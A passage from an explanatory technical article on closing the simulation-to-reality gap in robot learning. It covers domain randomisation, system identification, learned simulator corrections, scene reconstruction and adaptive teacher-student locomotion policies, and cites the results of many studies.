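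In a harder test, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). They varied sizes, masses, friction and gravity in the simulator, and added effects it lacked, such as play in the motors, delays and small random forces on the block. They then trained further policies with some of this variation left out, and gave each policy ten trials on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one rotation or completed 50 rotations.

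| Left out of training | Median number of rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Variation in physical properties | 2 |
| Effects that the simulator lacked | 2 |
| All of these | 0 |

With randomisation, a robot hand that otherwise mostly failed immediately could usually do the task several times in a row. But it still did less well in reality than in simulation. The full policy had a median of 50 rotations in simulation, the most a trial allowed, while its real trials ranged from 1 rotation to 50.

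Randomisation also made training much slower. Without it, the policy learned the task in simulation from about 3 years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours on a large cluster of computers. With full randomisation, it needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours, to do equally well.

Some failures came from things the researchers had not varied or simulated. The edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole on the real hand that the simulated hand didn't have. The real hand never managed more than a few rotations of a sphere, perhaps because the researchers had not randomised any of the properties that govern rolling.

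The ranges are also difficult to choose by hand, because a range that is too narrow may exclude real conditions and one that is too wide may make the task too hard to learn. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced *automatic domain randomisation*, which gradually makes the simulated worlds harder during training. For the puck, training might begin with μ fixed at 0.3 and widen the range whenever the policy performs well enough on the current one.

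The same type of hand could then solve a Rubik's cube, though unreliably. It succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 rotations and in only 20% when it needed 26, the hardest case, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019). An attempt failed if the hand stalled or dropped the cube, according to the article *Cube Controversy*. If errors are independent, a 60% success rate over 15 rotations implies about 97% per rotation, which would give a success rate of about 41% over 26 rotations. The actual rate was lower, either by chance or because something besides the number of rotations made the longer attempts harder.

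The hand also worked with two fingers tied together and while wearing a glove, though the simulation had included neither. But the training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube*.

### When does randomisation provably help?

The puck example suggests that a policy trained on an average can fail badly in the real world. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which this can't happen. They measured the policy's regret, which is how far its real-world return falls short of the best possible return.

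Their argument starts with *M* simulated worlds, one of which matches reality. Suppose that some policy, however it was made, has a regret of at most *C* in every one of these worlds. Its average regret is then at most *C*. The policy with the highest average return has the lowest average regret, so its average is also at most *C*, and its regrets over all *M* worlds add up to at most *MC*. No regret can be negative, so

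$$\text{Regret}(\pi_{\text{avg}},\,\text{real}) \le MC$$

This helps only if a policy with a small *C* exists. No single push of the puck does well on every table, so *C* is large for single pushes. A policy with memory can instead try a few informative actions, identify which world it is in, and then do whatever is best there. For example, a gentle push at 0.5 m/s moves the puck 6.4 cm if μ is 0.2 but only 2.1 cm if μ is 0.6. The policy could use that distance to choose its second push.

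Chen and colleagues use policies of this sort to limit the regret over a task of *H* steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. If the worlds differ clearly from one another, the regret grows no faster than the cube of log *H*. If some of them are nearly alike, it is at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}$$

where *D* is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, a task 100 times as long costs only 10 times as much regret, so the loss per step shrinks. Without memory, the policy can't achieve this in the worst case.

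The guarantee assumes that training finds the policy that performs best on average across the simulated worlds, and that one of those worlds matches reality. When properties vary continuously, the program must have a reasonable chance of drawing a world close to the real one. The robot must also be able to undo its mistakes, which a hand that has dropped its block cannot do. Otherwise, the regret can grow in proportion to *H*, the worst possible rate.

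The limit is also of little use for short tasks. With 10 worlds, a *D* of 10 and an assumed constant factor of 1 (the formula does not specify it), the limit drops below the trivial value of *H* only after about 1.7 million steps. At the OpenAI hand's 12 decisions per second, that is about 38 hours of continuous work.

Experiments with the robot hand suggest that memory helps a policy adapt to the world it is in. On the real hand, policies without memory managed a median of 3 or 3.5 rotations, compared with 13 for the policy with memory, although Andrychowicz and colleagues ran these tests at different times. Memory made no difference in a simulator without randomisation, as expected if the policy uses it to identify the current world. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory could be used to tell correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or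 smaller than average. The researchers suspect that the real hand dropped the block early in some trials because the policy had misjudged some property of its surroundings.

### Changing what the policy receives and controls

Engineers can sometimes reduce the need for randomisation, which takes training time, by choosing inputs and outputs that are nearly the same in simulation and reality. A policy that receives only depth images, for example, doesn't have to learn to ignore the colour of a table. Tobin and colleagues note that in earlier work, realistic simulated depth had transferred reasonably well, while realistic colour images alone had had limited success. Real depth images can still differ from simulated ones, though, because a depth camera may fail to measure a shiny object such as a pan and leave a hole in the image.

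Another option is to replace the image with *keypoints*, the positions of a few chosen points, such as the two ends of a pan's handle. Similarly, the policy for the OpenAI hand received only the positions of the five fingertips and the position and orientation of the block, not images. In some tests, a motion-capture system supplied these measurements. In others, a separate network, trained on randomised simulated images, estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras.

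That network's average error rose from 3 mm on simulated images to 9 mm on real ones, yet the median number of rotations fell only from 13 to 11.5. Andrychowicz and colleagues also chose not to use the hand's touch sensors, because the readings depend on things like air pressure and temperature that are hard to simulate. Leaving out a sensor means the policy loses any useful information that sensor would have provided.

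Engineers can also use a network to redraw simulated images so they look real before the policy trains on them, or to redraw real images so they look simulated before they reach the policy. Tobin and colleagues mention a method of the second type. But a network that learns only to match the overall look of the two sets could change what the images show. If pans are more common in the simulated images, it might add a pan to an image of an empty table.

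A policy's outputs matter for the same reason. A policy that controls the force of each motor depends on how well the simulator models the motors, while one that only chooses where the gripper should go leaves those details to the robot's own controller. The policies that guided Spot around a lobby also left the leg movements to its controller, so they could be trained without simulating its legs.

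### Robots that run programs

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) takes this further by having simulation and reality share a programming interface. A general-purpose AI model controls the robot by writing short programs that call a fixed set of operations, such as taking a picture or measuring an object's shape. Each operation means the same thing in both settings, but the software behind it differs. For instance, the interface calculates depth from a pair of colour images in simulation but gets it from depth cameras on the real robot.

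The robot learns by building a library of written advice and program templates, while the AI model's parameters stay the same. One copy of the model writes programs and suggests additions to the library. A second copy examines what went wrong, using facts that only the simulator can supply, but it must phrase its advice in terms of what the robot could observe. A third copy accepts an addition only if further simulated attempts support it. The system first learns local skills, such as grasping, and then how to combine them into longer tasks.

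He and colleagues tested the finished library on a real arm without further training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model wrote the programs in every row, and each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Library | Pick and place | Sorting | Arranging cubes into an equation | Putting an object in a drawer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | 35% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Task programs only | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 37.5% |
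| Local skills only | 80% | 80% | 65% | 0% | 56.25% |
| Both | 95% | 85% | 85% | 50% | 78.75% |

The library clearly helped, with 63 successes in 80 trials against 22. He and colleagues give no simulated scores for these four tasks, so the size of the gap between simulated and real performance is unclear. They argue that randomising appearance can waste training on irrelevant lighting and textures, but they didn't test a policy trained that way on the same tasks. Their system also relies on the AI model's ability to interpret real images, which it did not get from the simulator.

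A shared interface doesn't remove errors in the software behind it, and it can make the robot less responsive. In simulated tests, a rival system built around a conventional robot policy did better at tasks such as putting a book into a narrow compartment, which He and colleagues attribute to its tighter control of movement.

### Reasoning models trained in simulation

A reasoning model can also learn to control a robot directly, without a library of skills. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model that can interpret images. In each round, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text, and outputs how far the gripper should move and turn. The robot's software then calculates the joint angles and carries out the move. The researchers trained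 the model by trial and error in simulation, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested the model on a real two-armed robot that had not appeared in training. The robot had to push three blocks into a straight row with a set square, or lift one of ten objects by 10 cm.

| Model | Blocks aligned | Objects lifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robot training | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
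| Trained on other tasks with a simulated one-armed robot | 1 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 7 of 30 |
| Also trained on these two tasks with a simulated two-armed robot | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 30 |

These results show that skills learned in simulation carried over to a new robot. They are weaker evidence about the reality gap, because the original model also did very poorly in simulation, completing only 1.6% of tasks on LIBERO, a standard benchmark. The fully trained model aligned blocks in 79% of simulated attempts and lifted objects in 71%, compared with 60% for each in reality. The size of that drop is uncertain because the real tests used a different robot and had few trials.

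The fully trained model failed 12 times in the real world. In six cases it used up its limit of 25 rounds, in three it left the blocks out of line, in two it knocked the object over, and in one a tennis ball rolled away.

The simulated tests also show that a policy can ignore a change in appearance and still rely on a shortcut. Tang and colleagues compared their reasoning model with π<sub>0.5</sub>, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They used a version trained on demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks. When the objects looked different, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded 96% of the time and the reasoning model 60%. When a familiar scene came with a new instruction, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded less than 1% of the time, because it tended to repeat the task it had learned in that scene. The reasoning model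 succeeded 57% of the time.

The reasoning model still succeeds at few tasks. On the full set of tasks from its second simulator, it succeeded in 21 of 540 attempts, and 15 of those successes were on the two tasks it had trained on. Most failures happened because the attempt became too long for the model to process. The model is also slow, taking about 4 seconds to reason before each move even on very fast hardware.

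The arm comes to rest after every move. This probably helps with transfer, since errors in the simulated motors and delays matter less when the model gets a new observation before the next move. But it rules out skills that depend on speed. A robot controlled this way could push a puck all the way to the mark, but it couldn't release the puck at 1 m/s and let it slide.

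## Can the simulator be corrected with measurements from the real robot?

A single slide of the puck can tell engineers most of what they need to know about a table. Suppose the robot releases the puck at 1 m/s and it stops after 12.7 cm. Rearranging the sliding formula gives

$$\mu = \frac{v^2}{2gd} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 9.81 \times 0.127} \approx 0.4$$

The engineers put this value into the simulator and retrain the policy. The policy now releases the puck at about 1.15 m/s, and the real puck stops on the mark, 17 cm away.

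This is *system identification*, which means estimating a simulator's physical parameters from measurements of the real system. For a whole robot it usually has four steps:

1. The engineers run the real robot and record both the commands and the resulting movements.
2. They send the same commands to the simulated robot.
3. A program adjusts the simulator's parameters until the simulated movements match the recorded ones as closely as possible.
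4. The policy trains, or retrains, in the corrected simulator.

Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, corrected their simulations of several robot hands with measurements from the real ones. They moved the real and simulated robots in the same direction for the same time, then adjusted the simulated motors' control settings and force limits to reduce the difference between the two. They still varied friction and the objects' size and weight during training, since these can't be learned about the objects by measuring the motors.

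A method for legged robots in *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) measures the mismatch in step 3 with the average squared error in the joint angles:

$$\ell(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p)\big\|^2$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the list of joint angles at time step *i*, *n* is the number of steps, and *p* is the set of parameters. The four parameters for each joint are its inertia, a friction that grows with speed, a friction that doesn't, and a constant offset in its angle. The delay before commands take effect is one more parameter, so a robot with 12 joints has 49. The program replays the recorded commands in 4,096 simulations at once, each with different parameters, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for the set with the smallest error. During the recordings the robot hangs in the air on a fixed mount. This keeps the ground from disturbing the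 measurements, but the recordings therefore contain no information about how the feet grip a floor.

### When different parameters fit the same recording

A close match doesn't guarantee that the parameters are right. The stopping distance alone can't tell a rough table (μ = 0.4) from a weak arm that reaches 87% of its commanded speed on a smoother one (μ = 0.3). If *k* is the fraction of the commanded speed *v* that the arm reaches, the puck slides

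$$d = \frac{k^2v^2}{2\mu g}$$

and the recorded distances determine only the ratio *k*²/μ. Recording a hundred more slides at other speeds wouldn't help, because the two explanations agree about all of them. But they disagree about other motions. If the robot has to carry a pan one metre at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the first explanation predicts that it will take 1 second and the second predicts 1.15 seconds.

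Parameters are *identifiable* if the recordings are enough to determine their values. The engineers could make the parameters identifiable by timing the slide, which lasts 0.25 seconds under the first explanation and 0.29 seconds under the second.

*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) presents a way to choose test motions so that each parameter leaves a distinct effect. Its score for a motion uses a quantity called the Schur complement. For two parameters, this is

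$$a - \frac{b^2}{c}$$

where *a* and *c* measure how strongly each parameter affects the recording, and *b* measures how similar their effects are. The result is the information about the first parameter that remains when the second is also unknown. In the puck example, raising *k* by 1% lengthens the slide by 2%, and raising μ by 1% shortens it by 1%. That makes *a* = 2² = 4, *c* = (−1)² = 1 and *b* = 2 × (−1) = −2, so the score is 4 − 4/1 = 0. Timing the slide equally precisely raises the score to 0.5.

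The method gave more accurate parameters and policies that transferred better for two simulated legged robots and a simulated drone. On a real humanoid, the Booster K1, it made the simulation match the robot's movements more closely.

### A range of simulators instead of one

When measurements leave a parameter uncertain, engineers can train the policy on all the values that remain plausible. If the puck's measured release speed could be off by 5%, μ lies between about 0.36 and 0.44, a range narrow enough for a single push to work on every table in it.

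Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, automated this with a method called SimOpt. It starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over the simulator's parameters and trains a policy on worlds drawn from it. The real robot then runs the policy a few times, and the program runs the same policy in thousands of simulated worlds. For each world ξ, it compares the simulated observations with the real ones:

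$$D(\xi) = w_1\sum_t \big|W(o_t^{\xi} - o_t^{\text{real}})\big| + w_2\sum_t \big\|W(o_t^{\xi} - o_t^{\text{real}})\big\|^2$$

*W* sets how much each measurement counts, and *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> balance the plain error against the squared error, which gives large errors more weight. The program shifts the distribution towards worlds with a small *D*, and the cycle repeats. It limits the size of each shift because the policy was trained on the old distribution, so its behaviour in very different worlds would be a poor guide.

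One test task was to swing a peg on a soft rope into a slanted hole. Replaying recorded commands step by step from the real states would have required knowing the rope's exact shape at every step, and the researchers couldn't track it. SimOpt needed only the joint angles and the peg's position. The real robot missed the hole at first, but after two rounds with three real runs each, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In a second task, a robot initially pushed so hard on a drawer handle that its gripper came open. After an update, it opened the drawer in all 20 trials.

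Starting with a wide distribution instead can prevent the policy from learning the task. In a simulated version of the drawer task, the policy learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm. At 10 cm, it reached the handle but never learned to pull the drawer open. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and shifted it, and after five rounds the policy could handle a cabinet 22 cm from its expected position.

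SimOpt's distribution has a single peak. It can show that two parameters offset each other, as the flexibility and damping of the robot's joints did in the peg task, but it can't represent two quite separate explanations. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, allow several peaks. They start from Bayes' rule,

$$p(\xi \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \xi)\,p(\xi)$$

where *x* is a summary of the real recording. A simulator can produce a recording from given parameters, but it usually can't supply the probability *p*(*x* | ξ). The researchers therefore simulate many randomly chosen worlds and train a network to work backwards, from a recording to a distribution over the parameters that might have produced it. They then give the network the real recording. For a cart that balances a pole, it found more than one likely answer, such as a long, light pole or a short, heavy one.

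They also tested the method on a puck. A policy trained on friction values from 0.1 to 1 worked well when the robot could keep pushing the puck and correct its mistakes. When the robot had only one chance to slide the puck to a target, that policy did very poorly, and a policy trained on the range from BayesSim did better near the true friction. However, the "real" recordings came from the same kind of simulator with its settings hidden, so the simulator's equations were already correct. With a physical robot, the method could return a narrow range around a wrong value that compensates for physics missing from the simulator.

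### Learning the physics that the simulator lacks

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish incorrect parameters from effects that the simulator leaves out, such as wear. No friction coefficient will reproduce a motor delay that the simulator doesn't include. Engineers can add an equation for the missing effect by hand or train a neural network to model it.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, took the second approach with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They kept ordinary physics for its rigid body and its contact with the ground, which they could model well. The motors were harder to model because each one drives its joint through a spring and its control software adds delays. An existing set of equations for the motors had nearly a hundred parameters.

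The researchers replaced those equations with a small network with three hidden layers of 32 units. For each joint, the network receives the speed and the distance from the commanded angle, measured now, 0.01 seconds ago and 0.02 seconds ago, and outputs the turning force. To collect training data, the researchers moved the robot's feet up and down at different speeds while pushing the robot by hand. They collected over a million samples in less than four minutes because they recorded all 12 motors at once. On recordings held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of an ideal motor that responds instantly.

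The robot fell before completing a step when its policy had been trained with the ideal motor, or with hand-written equations that the researchers had tuned for over a week. Using the policy trained with the network, it walked for five minutes without falling. With another policy, it ran at 1.5 m/s, compared with 1.58 m/s in simulation and its previous record of 1.2 m/s. All the policies trained on randomly varied masses and joint positions, so the motor model is the likely reason for the difference in walking.

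A network can also correct the whole simulator instead of replacing one part. A *residual model* *g* learns the difference between what the simulator predicts and what happens:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t)$$

The racing drone Swift used residual models based on data from real flights. It won several races against each of three human champions, as Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023).

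Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, correct the command instead of the predicted result:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Suppose a real arm reaches only 87% of its commanded speed. The correction Δ turns a command of 1 m/s into 0.87 m/s inside the simulator, so the simulated arm falls short by the same amount. A policy trained there learns to command 1.15 m/s when it needs 1 m/s. The engineers remove Δ before running the policy on the real robot, because the real motor already falls short.

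To learn Δ, the researchers record the real robot's commands and movements and replay them in the simulator. A network learns by trial and error to adjust the commands so that the simulated robot stays close to the recording, and it is penalized for large adjustments. The researchers first tested this by treating a second simulator as the real world. The table shows how far, on average, the robot's body parts were from their recorded positions when the researchers replayed the commands in the first simulator.

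| Correction to the simulator | Error after 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 mm | 33.3 mm | 80.8 mm |
| Fitted parameters | 19.4 mm | 32.1 mm | 77.6 mm |
| Learned correction to the predicted state | 24.4 mm | 36.5 mm | 68.1 mm |
| Learned correction to the command | 19.9 mm | 26.8 mm | 37.9 mm |

Fitting the simulator's parameters hardly helped, but the search covered only the body's centre of mass, its weight and the motors' control settings, so a broader search might have done better. Correcting the predicted state did slightly better than correcting the command on a measure that ignored the whole body's drift. But policies trained with the state correction sometimes failed in the second simulator, while those trained with the command correction always completed their motions.

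The real tests used the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 23 joints in this setup. Learning a correction for all of them would have taken more than 400 recorded motions, and the jumps and kicks overheated the motors and damaged two robots. The researchers therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. The average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball celebration that was not among the recorded motions. They compared the corrected policy only with the uncorrected one, so the real tests don't show whether fitted parameters would have done as well.

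### Making the robot match the simulator

Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, leave the simulator alone and change how the real motors behave. In their simulator, each joint moves like a weight on a damped spring:

$$I\ddot\theta = K_p(\bar\theta - \theta) - D\dot\theta + f$$

The angle θ is the joint's position and θ̄ is the policy's target. *I* is the inertia, *K<sub>p</sub>* the stiffness of the spring, *D* the damping and *f* any outside force. A fast program in each real joint makes the motor follow the same equation. One part of the program calculates the electric current that should produce the ideal movement, and another corrects any deviation. A third estimates forces such as friction and cancels them. The actual movement *y* is then

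$$y = \Big(1 + \frac{\Delta P}{1+PK}\Big)Fr + \frac{P}{1+PK}\,d$$

where *r* is the target, *Fr* is the ideal response to it, *P* is the motor's own response, Δ*P* is the relative error in the engineers' model of the motor, *K* is the strength of the feedback and *d* is a disturbance. Strong feedback shrinks both unwanted terms. If *PK* is 9, for example, a 20% error in the motor model changes the movement by only 2%.

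The researchers measured how far the real movements strayed from the simulated ones, with five trials per controller in each task:

| Motor controller | One joint following a wave | Gripper of a seven-joint arm tracing a figure of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Factory setting | 2.8° | 37 mm |
| Simple hand-tuned controller | 1.9° | 4.7 mm |
| New controller, without cancelling disturbances | 0.15° | 2.6 mm |
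| Full new controller | 0.10° | 1.3 mm |

Simple tuning achieved most of the improvement for the arm, though the new controller still cut the remaining error by 72%. Yamamori and colleagues also tried the ASAP method on the arm and found it not much better than the factory setting. This may not be a fair test of the original method, because they describe adding the learned correction to the deployed policy's commands, whereas Gao and colleagues use it only in the simulator.

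The approach still needs a rough measurement of each motor, and it can't make a motor exceed its maximum force or speed. It suits motors with high gear ratios, where the motor's own inertia dominates. The researchers also got a humanoid to walk and a wheeled robot to climb a slope without further training. However, they varied friction and other properties in the simulator, and they report no success rates for these demonstrations. A better motor controller also can't correct the simulated friction between a hand and a hammer.

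### Rebuilding a scene from images

A simulator also needs the shapes of the objects around the robot. In the *real-to-sim-to-real* approach, a program reconstructs the scene from camera images and adds physical properties such as weight and friction. The policy trains in this copy and then runs in the real scene.

*ZeroBot* (Kapelyukh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this fast enough to do on the spot. A camera on the robot's wrist takes one colour and depth image, and a person clicks on the object and specifies where it should end up. An AI model generates a 3D shape of the whole object from the picture in about ten seconds, including the side the camera can't see. The depth image supplies the object's size. The policy then trains with 256 simulated robots at once.

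Most of the training speed comes from starting each attempt with the gripper already touching the object, at a point that looks promising according to the policy's value estimates. This avoids spending time simulating the reach through empty space. On the real robot, ordinary path-planning software moves the gripper to the chosen point before the policy takes over.

The robot succeeded in 87% of attempts, after an average of 119 seconds of training. The six tasks included rolling a can up a ramp and pulling a bottle off a crowded shelf. The researchers repeated each task ten times, with a new reconstruction and a new policy every time. When the simulation included only the visible part of the object's surface, the robot did worse on all six tasks, partly because its fingers hit the parts that had been left out.

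In another test, the robot had to open a microwave. It succeeded 80% of the time with a shape generated from one image, which took 23 seconds to make. A scan from 164 views led to a higher success rate but took 443 seconds.

ZeroBot avoids some of the harder parts of the reality gap. The policy never receives an image, because separate software tracks the object and supplies its position. The method reconstructs only shape. Every object gets the same mass, and people specified how the microwave door turns. A picture can't show whether an opaque bottle is full, and a wrong weight can make a task fail, as it did for the robot that knocked away a plastic bin lighter than the simulated one. Kapelyukh and colleagues also assume a clear view of a single object against a still background.

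An earlier evaluation, *Is Single-View Mesh Reconstruction Ready for Robotics?* (2025), was less encouraging. It found that models that did well on computer-vision tests failed to meet the needs of robotics, which include stable shapes that don't overlap and the ability to handle partly hidden objects. The two results are compatible because ZeroBot used unobstructed views and a robot can often grasp a bottle whose simulated shape is slightly wrong.

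World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes broader claims. The company says its system reproduces the appearance, shape and physics of a real task and creates thousands of variations. It says that policies trained only in these simulations work for hours on various real robots, and that the simulations predict which policies will fail. The technology is the company's own and proprietary, so outsiders will find these claims hard to check.

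### How far does a correction reach?

A correction is reliable only near the motions that the engineers measured. Suppose they record the puck only at 1 m/s, and it slides 4 cm less than in the simulator. A residual model might learn to subtract 4 cm from every slide. At 2 m/s the real puck slides 17 cm less than in the uncorrected simulator, so the corrected simulator would still be wrong by 13 cm. Fitting the friction coefficient would give the right distance at both speeds, but only if friction is the cause and doesn't change with speed.

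ANYmal's motor network shows the effect on a real robot. Its error rose from 0.74 newton-metres on motions like those in its training data to 0.97 on the motions of the trained policies. That was still far below the 5.74 error of the ideal motor model, partly because the researchers had deliberately recorded a wide range of movements. They found that recording too narrow a range of frequencies caused unnatural oscillations even during training in simulation.

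More recordings of the same kind may add little. When Gao and colleagues used ten times as much data from their second simulator, the retrained policy's error fell by only 0.65%. The improvement in the basketball celebration shows that a correction can extend to some new motions, but that test covered only one motion and a correction to the ankles.

Retraining makes the problem worse because it changes how the robot moves. The new policy may also exploit errors in the correction, as ANYmal policies exploited errors in the learned simulator that Singh audited. SimOpt reduces the risk by measuring the real robot again after each round of training. This is practical for a robot moving a peg on a rope, but much less practical for a jumping humanoid that may break during the recordings.

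A correction can also become outdated as motors wear or engineers replace parts. Some policies keep working despite such changes. ANYmal's policy worked unmodified for more than three months, even after Hwangbo and colleagues added about 2 kg of equipment and installed a drive with a spring three times as stiff. But if somebody moves the puck robot to a smoother table with μ = 0.2, the release speed that was right for the old table will send the puck 34 cm, twice the distance to the mark.

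## Can a robot notice and adapt to the difference while it is running?

A robot can use a failed push to correct the next one. On the smoother table, where the puck slid 34 cm instead of 17, the sliding formula gives a friction coefficient of about 0.2. A second puck released at about 0.82 m/s then stops on the mark. The robot can make this correction from a record of what it did and what happened next, without a new simulation.

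A policy with memory can learn to make such corrections without anyone giving it the formula. But a walking robot may not get a second attempt, because the first mistake can make it fall. It has to estimate what the ground is like within a step or two, from how its joints move. Learning this from rewards alone is hard, since the policy must learn to walk and to interpret its joint readings at the same time.

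### Learning from a teacher that knows the friction

*Teacher-student training* splits the problem in two. It uses *privileged information*, which is known in simulation but which the real robot can't observe, such as the exact friction under each foot.

1. A teacher policy learns the task by trial and error in varied simulated worlds. It receives the privileged information, which part of its network compresses into a short list of numbers.
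2. A student policy receives only readings from sensors that the real robot has, but it gets a recent history of them.
3. The student controls the simulated robot. At every step, the program calculates what the teacher would have done in the same situation.
4. Training adjusts the student until it closely reproduces the teacher's actions and the teacher's list of numbers.
5. Engineers put the student on the real robot. The teacher stays in the simulator.

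The student has to control the robot in step 3. If the teacher controlled it, the student would train only on good walking and wouldn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used this method on ANYmal. Their student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\bar a - a\|^2 + \|\bar l - l\|^2$$

where *a* is the student's action, *l* is its list of numbers, and the bars mark the teacher's versions. The teacher knew the height of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. The student had no camera and relied on sensors inside the robot, with a memory of two seconds.

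The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water. It never failed in the forest tests, where an earlier hand-designed controller often did. It also completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. Carrying a 10 kg load that nobody had simulated, it still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the older controller couldn't climb any.

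The researchers tested in simulation which parts of the method mattered. A student with a 0.4-second memory, trained by trial and error without a teacher, couldn't manage a slope or a step. Memory length mattered little on even slopes but a lot on steps, especially for the hind legs. This makes sense because the hind legs reach a step after a front foot has hit it. The robot also learned to lift a trapped foot higher on the next swing without being programmed to do so.

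### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the teacher's walking network and replaces only the part that needs privileged information. In simulation, an encoder compresses 17 values, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers, *z*. A second network learns to estimate *z* from the robot's last half-second of movements and commands. On the real robot, the second network updates this estimate ten times a second, while the walking network outputs actions a hundred times a second.

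Estimating eight numbers can be easier than estimating all 17 facts, because the robot needs to know only what affects its next action. For example, a rough table and a weak arm both require the same faster push, so a robot that only slides pucks doesn't need to know which of them made the puck stop early.

The researchers compared several policies in simulated worlds whose properties changed about once a second and sometimes fell slightly outside the training ranges:

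| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Walking network with the estimate switched off | 52.1% |
| Estimates all 17 facts | 56.5% |
| Domain randomisation, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimates the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Knows the true eight numbers | 76.2% |

The 11-point difference between 62.4% and 73.5% is probably the fairest measure of how much adaptation adds. The network in the first row was trained with the true eight numbers and then had to run without them, so it may do worse than a policy that never had them.

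On a real 12 kg four-legged robot, the method succeeded in 90% of runs across oily plastic, with plastic wrapped around the robot's feet. In one run, two of the eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip. The robot then regained its rhythm, and the two numbers kept their new values while the surface stayed slippery. The robot could also carry up to 12 kg, although it had trained with loads of only up to 6 kg. Its success rate on the stairs of a hiking trail was lower, at 70%. Most of the indoor tests had only five trials, so their success rates are rough estimates.

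### Longer memories and newer robots

Half a second of memory is enough to detect a slip but may be too short to work out how an unfamiliar body moves. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. The policy can use about 18 seconds of memory and keeps it after a fall, so a failed attempt can improve the next one.

In simulation tests, LocoFormer controlled ten commercial and research robots that had not appeared in training. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. A policy with just over a second of memory averaged 0.78, even though it also received a description of each robot's body. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, LocoFormer scored 0.87 and the short-memory policy 0.07. The type of network also mattered, since another type with a memory,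 trained in the same way, averaged 0.37.

The same LocoFormer policy also ran on real robots. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it kept walking on the other three legs, though it had never practised this. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it began to step.

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) returns to estimating physical properties directly, because engineers can read the estimates during a trial. In tests on a real four-legged robot, the adaptive policy kept the robot walking steadily with a 5 kg load, or with one front leg restricted to 30% of its normal range, while a policy without adaptation failed. The adaptive policy also failed occasionally in the most extreme settings.

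Even small errors in a student's estimates can matter for a humanoid, which is easier to unbalance than a four-legged robot. *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026) found that these errors changed the robot's actions enough to impair its balance and its control of the rickshaw. It then trained the action network and the estimator together in a further round of trial and error, so that the actions suited the imperfect estimates. *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) instead tries to help a humanoid extract better information from its history by also training it to predict what will happen next.

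### What if nobody simulated the cause?

A student can only match its observations to the worlds it trained in. Suppose the puck policy trained on level tables with different amounts of friction, and is then used on a table with μ = 0.3 that slopes by just under 6 degrees. A puck pushed uphill stops as early as it would on a level table with μ = 0.4, so the policy pushes harder, as it would on that rougher table. This correction works uphill, even though the extra resistance comes from the slope. But if the next target is 17 cm downhill, a push chosen for μ = 0.4 sends the puck 34 cm.

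The robot misreads its own recent history. In training, a short slide always meant high friction, but here it doesn't. The policy cannot represent a slope, so it falls back on the closest match from its training.

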